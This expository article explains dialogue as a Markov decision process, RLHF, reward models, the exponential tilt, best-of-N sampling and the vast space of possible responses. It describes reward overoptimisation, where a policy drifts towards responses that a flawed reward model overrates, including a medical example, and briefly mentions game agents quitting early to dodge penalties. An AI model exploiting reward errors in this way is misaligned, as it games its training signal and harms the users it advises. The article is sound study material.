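# Dialogue as a Markov decision process: very large action spaces and the safety of learned rewards

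## Markov decision processes and learned rewards

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of repeated decisions. At each step a decision-maker sees the current situation, picks an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new situation that depends on the action and on chance. The model came out of operations research in the 1950s. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, uses it as the standard description of a task.

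Developers of chat assistants work within the same framework. The assistant decides what to write next, and the reward is a score for how good the response is. Nobody has a formula for a good response, so developers train a second model on human judgements to predict the score, and then train the assistant to score well. The safety problem arises when the second model is accurate on average but badly wrong on some responses. Training pushes the assistant towards high-scoring responses, including any that the second model overrates, and there are far more possible responses than anyone could check. Stating the problem exactly requires a few definitions from reinforcement learning and language model training.

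### States, actions, returns and regret

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define a Markov decision process by six ingredients:

- a set of states;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s;
- a probability distribution over starting states;
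- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" refers to a restriction on the transitions. They depend on the present state and action and on nothing that happened earlier.

A workshop with one machine is a small example of a Markov decision process. Each day the machine is either good or worn, and the owner either runs it or repairs it.

| State | Action | Reward | State on the next day |
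|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Run | 24 | Good with probability 0.6, worn with probability 0.4 |
| Good | Repair | 0 | Good |
| Worn | Run | 3 | Worn |
| Worn | Repair | 0 | Good |

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards along the way, each one shrunk by the discount factor once for every step of delay:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

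With γ = 0.5, a profit of 24 tomorrow counts as 12 today. Since every step involves chance, we compare policies by their expected return, J(π), where π is the policy.

One policy is to run a good machine and repair a worn one. Its expected return is G from a good machine and W from a worn one. Then W = 0 + 0.5G, and G = 24 + 0.5(0.6G + 0.4W), which gives G = 40 and W = 20. No other policy does better. Always running the machine has an expected return of 36 from a good machine and 6 from a worn one.

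Regret is the shortfall against the policy chosen for comparison, usually the best one:

regret(π) = J(best policy) − J(π)

The always-run policy therefore has a regret of 4 if the machine starts good and 14 if it starts worn.

Regret depends on the true rewards, even when a policy was computed from wrong ones. Suppose the owner estimates the profit from running a worn machine at 12 when it is really 3. A planner who solves the problem perfectly with that estimate will always run the machine, expecting 24 from a worn machine but getting 6. If the owner has always repaired worn machines, the workshop's records contain no day on which a worn machine ran, so the owner could not discover the mistake from them.

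### A language model as a policy

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training methods that turn a raw language model into an assistant, gives the resulting probability of a whole text as a product over its tokens. For a history x (everything said in the conversation up to the assistant's next response) and a response y made up of the tokens y₁, …, y_T, the product is

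π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. The language model is thus a policy in the sense above, with the history as the state and the response as the action. Its output layer gives every token a probability above zero, so every possible response also has a probability above zero, though nearly all of these probabilities are tiny.

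### Learning a reward from comparisons

The workshop owner can read the reward off the accounts, but no comparable figures exist for a response to a medical question or a request for a poem. Hand-written reward functions have a poor record. Kaufmann and colleagues mention game-playing programs that left the game early to avoid negative rewards. Asking people to score every response during training is little better, because the program would have to wait for each score and people struggle to score consistently.

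People find it easier to say which of two responses is better. The usual way to turn such answers into a reward is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a hidden positive strength and takes the chance that a beats b to be a's share of their combined strength. If the strength of a response is the exponential of its reward, this becomes

P(a preferred to b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

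Here σ is the logistic function. If two responses have equal rewards, each is equally likely to be preferred. If one response's reward is higher by 1, it has a 73% chance of being preferred, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%. The model therefore allows for judges occasionally choosing the response with the lower reward.

A reward model is a model trained on such judgements to predict the true reward, the score that the designers would give if they judged the response correctly. The true reward is r and the learned one is r̂. Lambert describes the common construction: take a language model, attach a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the text into a single number, and adjust the whole to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a comparison in which the judge chose a over b, the training loss is

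loss = −log σ(r̂(x, a) − r̂(x, b))

The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. Training lowers the average loss over all the comparisons. It typically makes only one pass through the data, because further passes tend to overfit.

The formula depends only on differences between rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a given history leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the overall level of the reward for that history. This level does not matter when the task is to choose among responses to the same history.

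A more serious problem is that the loss measures how well the reward model predicts preferences between collected pairs, while developers use the model to train a policy that writes its own responses. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that this mismatch can lead to suboptimal policies. They also note that the method tacitly assumes that the learned reward and the true reward have the same optimal policy. A good score on held-out comparisons does not establish that the two optimal policies match.

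### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The full procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In its classic form it has three steps:

1. Developers train a language model on example conversations until it answers questions instead of merely continuing the text.
2. They collect comparisons between responses and fit a reward model to them.
3. They let the language model respond to a fresh batch of prompts, score the responses with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

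According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT followed, used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. In the usual set-up, each episode ends after one response, so the return has a single term and the discount factor has no effect.

RLHF is now one of several training stages. For mathematics and code, developers also train on rewards that a program can verify, without a model of human preferences. They still use learned rewards for qualities that no program can check, such as tone or judgement. In the three-step version of RLHF, developers finish the reward model before they start training the policy with reinforcement learning. Kaufmann and colleagues also describe a loop in which people keep comparing the policy's latest behaviour and the reward model keeps updating.

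The language model as it stands before the third step is the reference policy, π_ref. It already writes well, and developers do not want the search for reward to wreck it. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from it, and the standard penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. If the reference policy gives two responses probability 0.5 each and the new policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.37. Swapping the two policies changes it to 0.51. Because of this asymmetry it is not strictly a distance, although practitioners often call it one. The divergence is an average over the new policy's responses, so the penalty is largest for responses that the new policy writes often and the reference policy almost never writes. Developers estimate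 it by sampling responses from the new policy and comparing the log-probabilities that the two models assign to them.

For each history, training then aims to maximise

E[r̂(x, y)] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over responses y drawn from π, and β is the strength of optimisation. A large β means a light penalty and a hard push towards reward. Much of the literature, Lambert's book included, uses the letter β for the penalty weight itself, in which case a large β means the opposite.

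### The exponential tilt

This objective has an exact solution. Multiply each response's reference probability by exp(β × reward) and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π_β(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(β r̂(x, y)) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(β r̂(x, y))

This policy is the exponential tilt of the reference policy. The proof needs only the definition of the divergence:

E[r̂(x, y)] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π_ref)

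= −(1/β) E[ log( π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) exp(β r̂(x, y))) ) ]

= (1/β) log Z(x) − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π_β)

The first term of the last line does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π = π_β, so π_β is the unique optimum. Adding a constant to every reward for the same history multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels, so π_β is the same even though comparisons leave that constant undetermined.

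Suppose the reference policy has two responses to some history, an ordinary one with probability 0.99 and an odd one with probability 0.01. The reward model scores them 0 and 5. At β = 1 the odd response's weight grows from 0.01 to 0.01 × e⁵, or about 1.48, and after rescaling its probability is 60%. At β = 2 it is 99.6%. The move to 60% adds 2.1 in divergence and raises the average learned reward by almost 3, so at β = 1 the gain in reward exceeds the penalty. The calculation is the same whether or not the odd response deserved its 5. The discussion of remedies covers what the penalty can and cannot prevent in such cases.

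Real training adjusts a network step by step and only approximates the tilt, but the formula gives the target that the training is approaching. It also underlies a popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model. Solved for the reward, the formula gives

r̂(x, y) = (1/β) log( π_β(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + a constant for each history

Developers can put this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the policy directly on the comparisons. Lambert stresses that the method still learns a reward model, which is implicit in the policy's probabilities. The learned reward may therefore still be wrong, even without the second step.

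### Best-of-N

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which requires no further training of the language model. The reference policy writes N responses to the same history, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. N sets the strength of the optimisation, much as β does for the tilt. Some chat products use related techniques in their premium tiers, spending extra computation on each answer. Rejection sampling uses the same procedure, commonly with 10 to 30 responses per prompt, and then trains the language model on the highest-scoring responses.

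Best-of-N can only return a response that the reference policy wrote, but this safeguard weakens as N grows. The odd response with probability 0.01 appears at least once in N independent draws with probability 1 − 0.99^N, and best-of-N returns it whenever it appears because its score of 5 is the highest. That happens 26% of the time with 30 draws and 63% of the time with 100.

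## How a conversation becomes a Markov decision process

The RLHF training described above ends each episode after one response. In a real conversation, the user replies, the assistant writes again, and its earlier messages affect what happens later. A Markov decision process can describe the whole exchange, just as it described the workshop with its machine. The state is everything the two sides have written so far, the action is the assistant's next message, and the user's reply is the random element.

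### The definition, item by item

*Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) defines the Markov decision process for assistants that hold long conversations. Its components are as follows, where u is a user's message, x is a history and y is a response.

- The state at turn k is the history x_k = (u₁, y₁, u₂, y₂, …, u_k). It always ends with a message from the user.
- The action is the response y_k, one complete message by the assistant. Any finite sequence of tokens is allowed.
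- The transition appends the response and the user's reply, so that x_{k+1} = (x_k, y_k, u_{k+1}). The reply has probability P(u_{k+1} | x_k, y_k).
- The reward is r(x_k, y_k). Jiang and colleagues also let it depend on the user's reply, so that a solved problem or a completed purchase can count. Averaging over the possible replies turns this back into a function of the history and the response.
- The starting state is the user's first message, drawn from whatever users tend to ask.
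- When the user leaves, the process enters an end state, where it stays and earns nothing more.

The discount factor works as before. Jiang and colleagues keep it below 1, while *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) uses no discounting and caps the number of turns instead. In that paper, the assistant writes the opening message, and the episode ends when the user accepts or rejects its offer.

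The probabilities P give the share of users who would send each possible reply, among all the users who would have reached a given history. Two people can write exactly the same messages and then continue differently, because one of them is in a hurry or has a condition that the messages don't mention. The process treats such differences as chance. Hidden facts about the user cause further problems once a conversation has several turns.

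### A question about two medicines

Suppose a user with a cold asks whether they can take paracetamol tablets (acetaminophen in the United States) with a cold-and-flu powder. Many of these powders contain paracetamol, and taking one of those with the tablets gives a double dose. The right answer depends on the powder's ingredients, which the user has not given. One possible conversation has three turns.

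| Turn | State | Action | What the user does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁, the opening question | y₁, a question about whether the powder's label lists paracetamol | u₂, confirms that it does |
| 2 | x₂ = (x₁, y₁, u₂) | y₂, advice not to take both at once, because they contain the same drug | u₃, mentions drinking the powder at noon and asks when the tablets are allowed |
| 3 | x₃ = (x₂, y₂, u₃) | y₃, four o'clock at the earliest, and at most four doses in 24 hours counting both products | Leaves |

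The assistant could have responded differently at every turn. To compare some of the options at the first turn, suppose that 70% of the users who ask this question have a powder containing paracetamol. A conversation earns 1 if the user leaves with correct advice, 0 if they leave with no advice or needlessly strict advice, and −5 if they take a double dose following the assistant's advice. There is no discounting.

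- A plain yes has an expected return of 0.7 × (−5) + 0.3 × 1 = −3.2.
- A plain no is right for 70% of users and needlessly strict for the others, which gives 0.7.
- The question about the label earns nothing by itself. If 10% of users leave without replying and the assistant advises the rest correctly, its expected return is 0.9.

Asking is the best of the three, although all of its value comes from later turns. *ATPO* (Cao, Bai et al., 2026) trains medical assistants on conversations with this structure. Patients' first messages often leave out information needed for a good answer, so at each turn the assistant either asks a clarifying question or gives a final answer, which ends the conversation.

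### Why the full history makes the process Markov

For the workshop, the Markov property is an assumption about machines. It would be false if a machine that had been worn for a month behaved differently from one that had been worn for a day. For a conversation with the full history as its state, the property holds however users behave:

P(x_{k+1} | x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, x_k, y_k) = P(x_{k+1} | x_k, y_k)

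x_k already contains the earlier histories and responses that appear only on the left, so conditioning on them again cannot change the prediction. The equation therefore holds even if the user is forgetful, resents the first response or changes the subject at every fifth message.

A smaller state does not guarantee this. Suppose the state were only the user's latest message. At the third turn of the medicine example, that message asks when the tablets are allowed and says that the user drank the powder at noon. Someone whose powder contains no paracetamol could send the same message, and the correct response would then be that they can take the tablets now. The two users would also react differently to the same response, so the latest message is not enough to choose a response or to predict what follows.

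But when the state is the full history, a conversation never returns to an earlier state, because histories only grow. Once two conversations differ by a single word, they are in different states from then on, so the states form a tree. The workshop has two states with two actions each, and a year of varied records would give about 90 days for each combination. In a log of conversations, a few common openings recur, and almost everything after them occurs once. Developers can deliberately collect two or more responses to the same history, as they do for comparisons, but even then they see only a handful of responses at one point in the tree.

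Treating the full history as the state rules out stitching, a technique that makes other kinds of recorded data more useful. If one workshop log shows a good way to get from a worn machine to a good one, and another shows a profitable way to run a good machine, a planner can join the two into a policy that neither log contains, because both logs pass through the same state. Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, suggest that stitching is impossible in dialogue because its histories form a tree whose branches never rejoin. They offer this as a hypothesis, but it follows directly from the definition when the state is the full history. A model can only generalize to a new history from its resemblance to other histories, and the Markov property does not guarantee that this works well.

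### The first dialogue systems to use the formalism

In the 1990s, designers of telephone information services wrote dialogue policies by hand, tried a few versions on users and kept the best. Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert argued in *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000) that a program could find the policy instead. They showed that any dialogue system can be described by a state space, a set of actions and a policy, and that with further assumptions about transition probabilities and costs it becomes a Markov decision process. They first estimated a model of the user from recorded data, then trained a reinforcement learning program on the simulated user. For an air travel service, the program learned a fairly complex policy that resembled one several research groups had designed by hand.

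The version that uses the full history as the state is about as old. In *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Singh, Kearns and colleagues defined a "true process" whose states are all possible dialogues and in which each action leads to a dialogue one turn longer. Because the number of states is unlimited and nobody knows the transition probabilities in advance, they instead used a state estimator, a function that compresses a dialogue into a few variables. For a train timetable service, six yes-or-no variables recorded which details of the journey the system had obtained and whether the user had confirmed all of them. Their program used 146 recorded dialogues to derive a sensible policy of asking for whatever is missing, confirming everything, and then closing.

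Compressing the state in this way loses the guarantee, as the same experiment showed. The six variables did not record whether the user had confirmed an individual detail, such as the city of departure. The state was therefore the same after a successful confirmation as before it, so a policy that chose to confirm the city in that state would have kept confirming it forever. The learned policy did not do this. Singh and colleagues could only hope that small violations of the Markov property would do little harm.

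### NJFun

*Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2002) reports tests with human callers of NJFun, an experimental telephone service built at AT&T around 2000 to help people find things to do in New Jersey. The system needed an activity, a place and a time of day from callers, and it often misrecognised what they said. The researchers call a transcript of the whole dialogue an "obvious but impractical" choice of state. They instead used seven features, including which detail the system was working on, how many times it had asked for that detail, how confident the speech recogniser was, and whether there had been trouble earlier in the call. Only 62 combinations of the seven features could occur.

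In 20 of the 62 states the right action was clear, and the designers fixed it. In each of the other 42 the system had two options. Depending on the state, it could ask either an open or a narrow question, or it could either confirm a detail it had heard or move on. This gives 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, different policies, too many to try on callers. With a Markov decision process, the designers only need to estimate what each of the 84 combinations of state and action leads to. A standard algorithm then computes the best policy for those estimates.

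54 AT&T employees called the system with six tasks, such as finding a place for winetasting near Lambertville in the morning, and completed 311 dialogues. Whenever the system had two options, it chose between them at random so the data would cover both. In the opening state, it used the narrow greeting 155 times and the open one 156 times. Only 8 states, all near the end of a dialogue, had fewer than 10 visits. The reward was 1 if the system finally searched its database for exactly the right activity, place and time, and −1 otherwise. Under the learned policy, the system started with an open question, switched to narrower ones when it had to ask again, and confirmed mainly when the recogniser's confidence was low.

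A further 21 employees then tested this policy in 124 dialogues.

| Measure | Random choices (training) | Learned policy (test) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 52% | 64% |
| First two tasks of each caller | 66% | 55% |
| Later four tasks | 46% | 69% |
| Callers' feedback, from −1 to 1 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

The overall improvement just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). A looser measure that gave partial credit improved significantly, as did completion of the later tasks, when callers had some practice. The drop on the first two tasks and the change in feedback are small enough to be due to chance. The system got better at what the reward measured, but callers did not like it noticeably more. Singh and colleagues also compared the learned policy with five standard hand-written ones, using the training dialogues that happened to follow each policy. The learned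 policy scored higher, but there were only 5 to 15 such dialogues per policy.

The estimated process also overestimated the reward of the policy it recommended. The predicted reward was 0.534, which corresponds to completing 77% of the tasks, but with new callers the policy earned 0.274, or 64%. For 1,000 policies picked at random, the predictions had tracked the average rewards in the training dialogues with a slope close to 1, but the estimates came from those same dialogues. Chance and a different group of callers may account for some of the gap. Some overestimation is also expected, because the policy with the highest estimate out of trillions tends to be one whose estimate is too high.

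NJFun had two protections against serious mistakes. Its designers had checked every action, so even random choices produced a dialogue that made sense to the caller, and the system had tried nearly every action many times. Both protections depended on having two actions per state. A language model that uses the full history as its state has neither.

### Tokens, responses and whole conversations

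A language model writes one token at a time, so an action can be a single token instead of a whole response. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) describe this version in *From r to Q*. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the transition deterministically adds the new token to the end. The number of actions is the size of the vocabulary, which Sodhi and colleagues put at around 50,000 for models of the GPT-2 type.

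If the action is a whole response and the episode stops there, the process is a contextual bandit, a decision problem in which the system takes one action per situation and the action has no later consequences. If the process also includes the user's replies, it is the Markov decision process defined at the start of this section.

| | Token | Response, one turn | Response in a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
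| Actions to choose from | The vocabulary | All token sequences | All token sequences |
| Decisions per episode | One per token, often hundreds | One | One per turn |
| Next state | Fixed by the action | None | Depends on the user's reply |
| Source of the histories | Prompts, plus the tokens written so far | Prompts from a dataset | The policy's own earlier responses and the users' replies |

The token column looks much more manageable than the one next to it, with tens of thousands of actions in place of an astronomical number. For a single turn, however, the two describe the same problem. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, as the previous section showed. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, define the reward of a response in the matching way, as the sum of the rewards of its tokens. Writing r_t for the reward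 of the t-th token, the expected return in the token version is

Σ_y π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}) × (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) = Σ_y π(y | x) r(x, y)

The right-hand side is the expected reward in the response version. Conversely, given any probabilities for whole responses, the probability of the next token is the total probability of the responses that begin with the text so far followed by that token, divided by the total probability of those that begin with the text so far. Every policy in one version therefore has a counterpart in the other with the same expected reward, so the best policies correspond and each policy has the same regret as its counterpart. The Kullback–Leibler penalty is also the same in both versions, because the logarithm of a product of token probabilities is the sum of their logarithms.

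The argument requires a discount factor of 1. With a factor of 0.99 per token, a reward given at the end of a 100-token response would count for only 37% of its value, so training would favor shorter responses. Lambert notes that RLHF implementations usually avoid discounting, which helps the algorithm treat all the tokens as parts of one action.

In the medicine example, suppose the assistant has four possible responses to the opening question, and the reward of each is its expected return. A plain yes has a reward of −3.2, a plain no 0.7, and the question about the label 0.9. The fourth response, yes on condition that the powder contains no paracetamol, has a reward of 0.8 because a few users will not check. The policy begins with "Yes" 20% of the time, with "No" 20% of the time, and with the first word of the label question 60% of the time. After "Yes", it stops half the time and adds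 the condition the other half.

In the response version, the four probabilities are 0.1 for the plain yes, 0.1 for the conditional yes, 0.2 for the no and 0.6 for the question. The expected reward is

0.1 × (−3.2) + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.44

In the token version, the first decision has only three options. The value of "Yes" is 0.5 × (−3.2) + 0.5 × 0.8 = −1.2, and the expected reward is

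0.2 × (−1.2) + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.44

Choosing among three first words is easy only if we already know that "Yes" has a value of −1.2. This value is an average over every response that begins with "Yes", weighted by how likely the policy is to write each one. If the policy learned always to add the condition, the value of "Yes" would rise to 0.8, even with the same user. With real responses, the average for a first token covers an enormous number of continuations. Treating each token as a decision therefore gives fewer options per decision than choosing a whole response at once, but the values of those options still depend on the same set of responses, which is too large to examine.

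### What the choice of action does affect

The two versions have the same best policy, but an algorithm may find it faster in one than in the other. If the whole reward arrives after the last token, the algorithm has to work out which of several hundred tokens contributed to it. In *DPO Meets PPO*, Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) spread the reward over the tokens instead. They train a model with direct preference optimisation, use its implicit reward to score each token, and then train on those scores with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The resulting model beat ordinary PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.1 points on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks of chat quality. It matched ordinary PPO's performance using an eighth of the data.

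A reward can be spread over the steps of a response in many ways without changing which responses are best. Rafailov and colleagues use a classic result for this. It lets one add Φ(next state) − Φ(present state) to the reward at every step, where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Over a whole response, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving Φ(end) − Φ(x). If Φ is zero at the end of every response, the total rewards of all responses to the same history change by the same amount, so their order stays the same. In the example, one could subtract 1.2 from the reward as soon as the policy writes "Yes" and add it back when the response ends.

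Better-placed rewards can speed up learning but cannot correct a wrong total. If the reward model overrates the plain yes by 5 points, the token rewards for that response will also add up to 5 points too many, however they are distributed. The optimal policy will therefore favour the plain yes exactly as much as in the response version. People also judge whole responses when they compare answers, so it is most natural to describe a reward model's errors in terms of responses.

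In a whole conversation, unlike a single turn, the user's replies make the transitions random, and the policy influences which histories it will face. The value of a response becomes its own reward plus the expected rewards of all later turns, which reinforcement learning calls the Q-value. In the medicine example, the clarifying question has a Q-value of 0.9, but a judge who scored the first turn in isolation might reasonably give it 0, since it contains no advice, and prefer the plain no.

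### What current training methods do

Standard RLHF combines the two single-turn versions. The reward model scores a complete response, as in a contextual bandit, and the optimiser then updates the policy token by token. Rafailov and colleagues call this combination a contradiction. According to Zhong and colleagues, open-source implementations of PPO connect the two versions by assigning the learned reward to the last token and giving each earlier token only its share of the Kullback–Leibler penalty. The total reward for the response stays the same, so this changes how fast the policy learns but not the training objective.

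This set-up does not include the user's next message. Lambert explains that the prompts come from a dataset and that the model's response does not determine the next prompt. A prompt may contain several earlier turns of conversation, but these were recorded beforehand. A policy trained this way on x₃ of the medicine example learns to respond to that history without ever having to produce it. Jiang and colleagues observe that most widely used RLHF software is still built for single turns, even though the success of a conversation often becomes clear only at its end.

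Training requires replies from a user, but real users are usually unavailable, so developers simulate them with another language model, which is hard to do faithfully. Cao and colleagues simulate patients for medical cases. The simulated patient has a list of facts about the case and answers only questions that the list covers, and the assistant has a limited number of turns to pick the right answer from several options. Their method uses both levels of action. Each response is one large action made up of many small ones, the tokens, and every token receives the credit assigned to the whole response. To estimate that credit, the program samples several responses at each turn, lets the simulated patient reply, and further explores the branches where its estimates are most uncertain. On the resulting benchmarks, an assistant with 8 billion parameters slightly outperformed GPT-4o, an older and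 much larger model from OpenAI.

Jiang and colleagues train without the simulator. They deploy a policy, record complete conversations, and train a model to estimate the Q-value, which is how well the rest of the conversation will go given a history and a response. They then use this model as the reward model in ordinary single-turn training, deploy the new policy, and start again. A theorem justifies this method. If, at every history, the new policy's responses have at least as high an average Q-value under the old policy as the old policy's own responses, then the new policy's expected return over the whole conversation is at least as high. This is because, by assumption, using the new policy for the first turn only and the old one afterwards does not lower the expected return. Using the new policy for the second turn as well does not lower it either, and the same step extends to all the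 later turns.

In six simulated negotiation tasks, the method outperformed the single-turn and multi-turn alternatives tested. But the theorem applies to exact Q-values, while the training uses learned ones. Jiang and colleagues point out that if the deployed policy nearly always responds to a history in the same way, the learned values will be reliable for only a small set of responses. They suggest varying the recorded responses more, for example by prompting the model to adopt a randomly chosen tone, length or use of emoji. NJFun could choose at random between its two actions and soon had plenty of data on both, but a few hundred varied responses to a history still leave almost all possible responses untried.

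## How many responses there are

NJFun had two actions in each state where it had a choice. A language model can write any finite string of tokens. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016) describes this action space as infinite because a response can have any length. Real systems cap the length, so the number of responses is finite but still enormous.

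A vocabulary of V tokens allows V^T different strings of T tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10⁵)^100 = 10^500 possible responses of 100 tokens. Such a response is short, about 77 English words at the 1.3 tokens per word that Gubler (2026) measured for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss in *Tokka-Bench*. The table uses Gubler's vocabulary sizes.

| Model | Tokens in the vocabulary | Strings of 100 tokens |
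|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 10^470 |
| GPT-4 | 100,263 | 10^500 |
| Llama 3.1 | 128,256 | 10^511 |
| Qwen3 | 151,669 | 10^518 |
| Kimi K2 | 163,842 | 10^521 |
| gpt-oss | 200,019 | 10^530 |
| Gemma 3 | 262,145 | 10^542 |

Newer models have vocabularies in the same range, with about 200,000 tokens for GPT-5 and 262,000 for Gemma 4 (Somide, 2026, *The African Language Tax*). The length of the response affects the number of possible responses much more than the size of the vocabulary does. Doubling the vocabulary multiplies that number by 2^100, or about 10^30, while doubling the length squares it, from 10^500 to 10^1000.

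These figures overstate the number of different texts, since several token strings can spell the same word. Counting words instead of tokens avoids this problem. A list of 20,000 words allows 10^331 sequences of 77 words, so a billion recorded responses to one history would cover a negligible share of them.

### Leaving out the nonsense

The obvious objection is that nearly all of these strings are nonsense. A hundred tokens drawn at random would be a jumble of word fragments, and no sensible model would write it. A fairer count gives more weight to the responses that a model is likely to write. The standard way to do this uses the entropy of the policy's responses to a history x:

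H(x) = −Σ_y π(y | x) log π(y | x)

The effective number of responses is exp(H). It equals K when the policy chooses among K responses with equal probability, and is smaller when some are more likely than others. The earlier example, with an ordinary response at probability 0.99 and an odd one at 0.01, has an entropy of 0.056, so its effective number is 1.06.

Nobody can add up this sum for a real model, but one can estimate the entropy from sampled responses. Because a response is a sequence of token choices, its entropy is the expected total of the entropies at each step. One can therefore add up the entropies of the next-token probabilities along each sampled response and average the totals.

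Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A fair coin toss has 0.69 nats. Suppose a model averages 0.5 nats per token, equivalent to choosing among e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 equally likely tokens. A 200-token response then has 100 nats of entropy, so the effective number of responses is e^100, or about 10^43.

The objection is right about proportions, because the effective number of responses, 10^43, is a tiny fraction of the 10^1000 possible strings. But 10^43 is still far too many for a dataset to cover. A billion samples from this model, all for the same history, would cover about one in 10^34 of them.

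### Measurements in chat models

Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) estimated this entropy for three models in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*. They tested a base version of each model, which had not been trained as an assistant, and an instruction-tuned version. They used 100 prompts for each of four tasks and sampled 100 responses per prompt. The table gives the average entropy of a whole response in nats, first for the base model and then for the tuned one.

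| Task | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 55.7 → 40.5 | 458 → 108 | 487 → 56.7 |
| Coding | 207 → 81.2 | 326 → 126 | 492 → 16.2 |
| Sentence completion | 826 → 112 | 969 → 188 | 1,084 → 513 |
| Story writing | 445 → 454 | 1,320 → 471 | 692 → 892 |

For the tuned models, the effective number of responses ranges from about 10^7 for Gemma's programs to 10^387 for its stories. The entropy per token ranges from 0.04 to 1.08 nats, with a median close to the 0.5 used in the worked example. At the low end, developers could conceivably collect ten million programs for one prompt, but not for every prompt users might send.

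Tuning reduced the total in ten of the twelve cases. Both exceptions were in story writing, where the tuned models had fewer options at each token but wrote longer responses. The base models often treated the prompt as a short text to continue.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the branching factor, which is exp(H/T) for responses of T tokens, or roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. In the models they tested, alignment training (instruction tuning and RLHF) typically cut it by a factor of 2 to 5. At the start of the response, it could fall by as much as a factor of 10, from 12 to 1.2. Small differences per token compound, so halving the branching factor over 200 tokens divides the effective number of responses by 2^200, or about 10^60.

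Much of this narrowing can happen before a reward model is involved. In one open-source training pipeline that Yang and colleagues examined, training on example responses lowered the branching factor for stories from 4.05 to 2.35. Further training on preferences, with either PPO or direct preference optimisation, lowered it only to 2.17. That still leaves about 10^67 effective responses of 200 tokens. In the 13-billion-parameter version of another model, OLMo-2, however, the preference stage had the larger effect.

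The remaining freedom is spread unevenly across tokens. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) measured token entropy in Qwen3-8B's reasoning on competition mathematics problems and found about half of the tokens below 0.01 nats and only a fifth above 0.672 nats. Yet a fifth of a 200-token text is 40 tokens, which at 0.672 nats each would contribute 27 nats, enough for an effective number of about 5 × 10^11 responses.

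Both sets of measurements leave out the least likely tokens. Cheng and colleagues used only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, although their main patterns held when they repeated the estimate with 5,000. Yang and colleagues kept the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. These cut-offs are reasonable for describing what a model usually writes, but an optimiser may use the responses they exclude.

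### What the narrowing changes for an optimiser

Suppose the reference policy writes some kind of response with probability p, and the reward model scores every response of that kind Δ points above all the others. After the exponential tilt, the odds of getting this kind of response are

p / (1 − p) × exp(βΔ)

A response with probability p becomes as common as all other responses combined when its advantage Δ equals (1/β) log((1 − p)/p), which is close to (1/β) log(1/p) for small p. If p is one in a thousand, the required advantage is 6.9/β. If alignment training makes the response a thousand times rarer, so that p is one in a million, the required advantage rises to 13.8/β. The increase is 6.9 points at β = 1, which is a serious obstacle, but only 0.69 points at β = 10.

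Narrowing gives much more protection against best-of-N, which would need around a million draws instead of a thousand to find the response. With the 10 to 30 draws common in rejection sampling, the response would almost never appear. Reinforcement learning falls in between. It also learns only from responses the policy writes, but training changes the policy, and each change can make more responses likely enough to sample.

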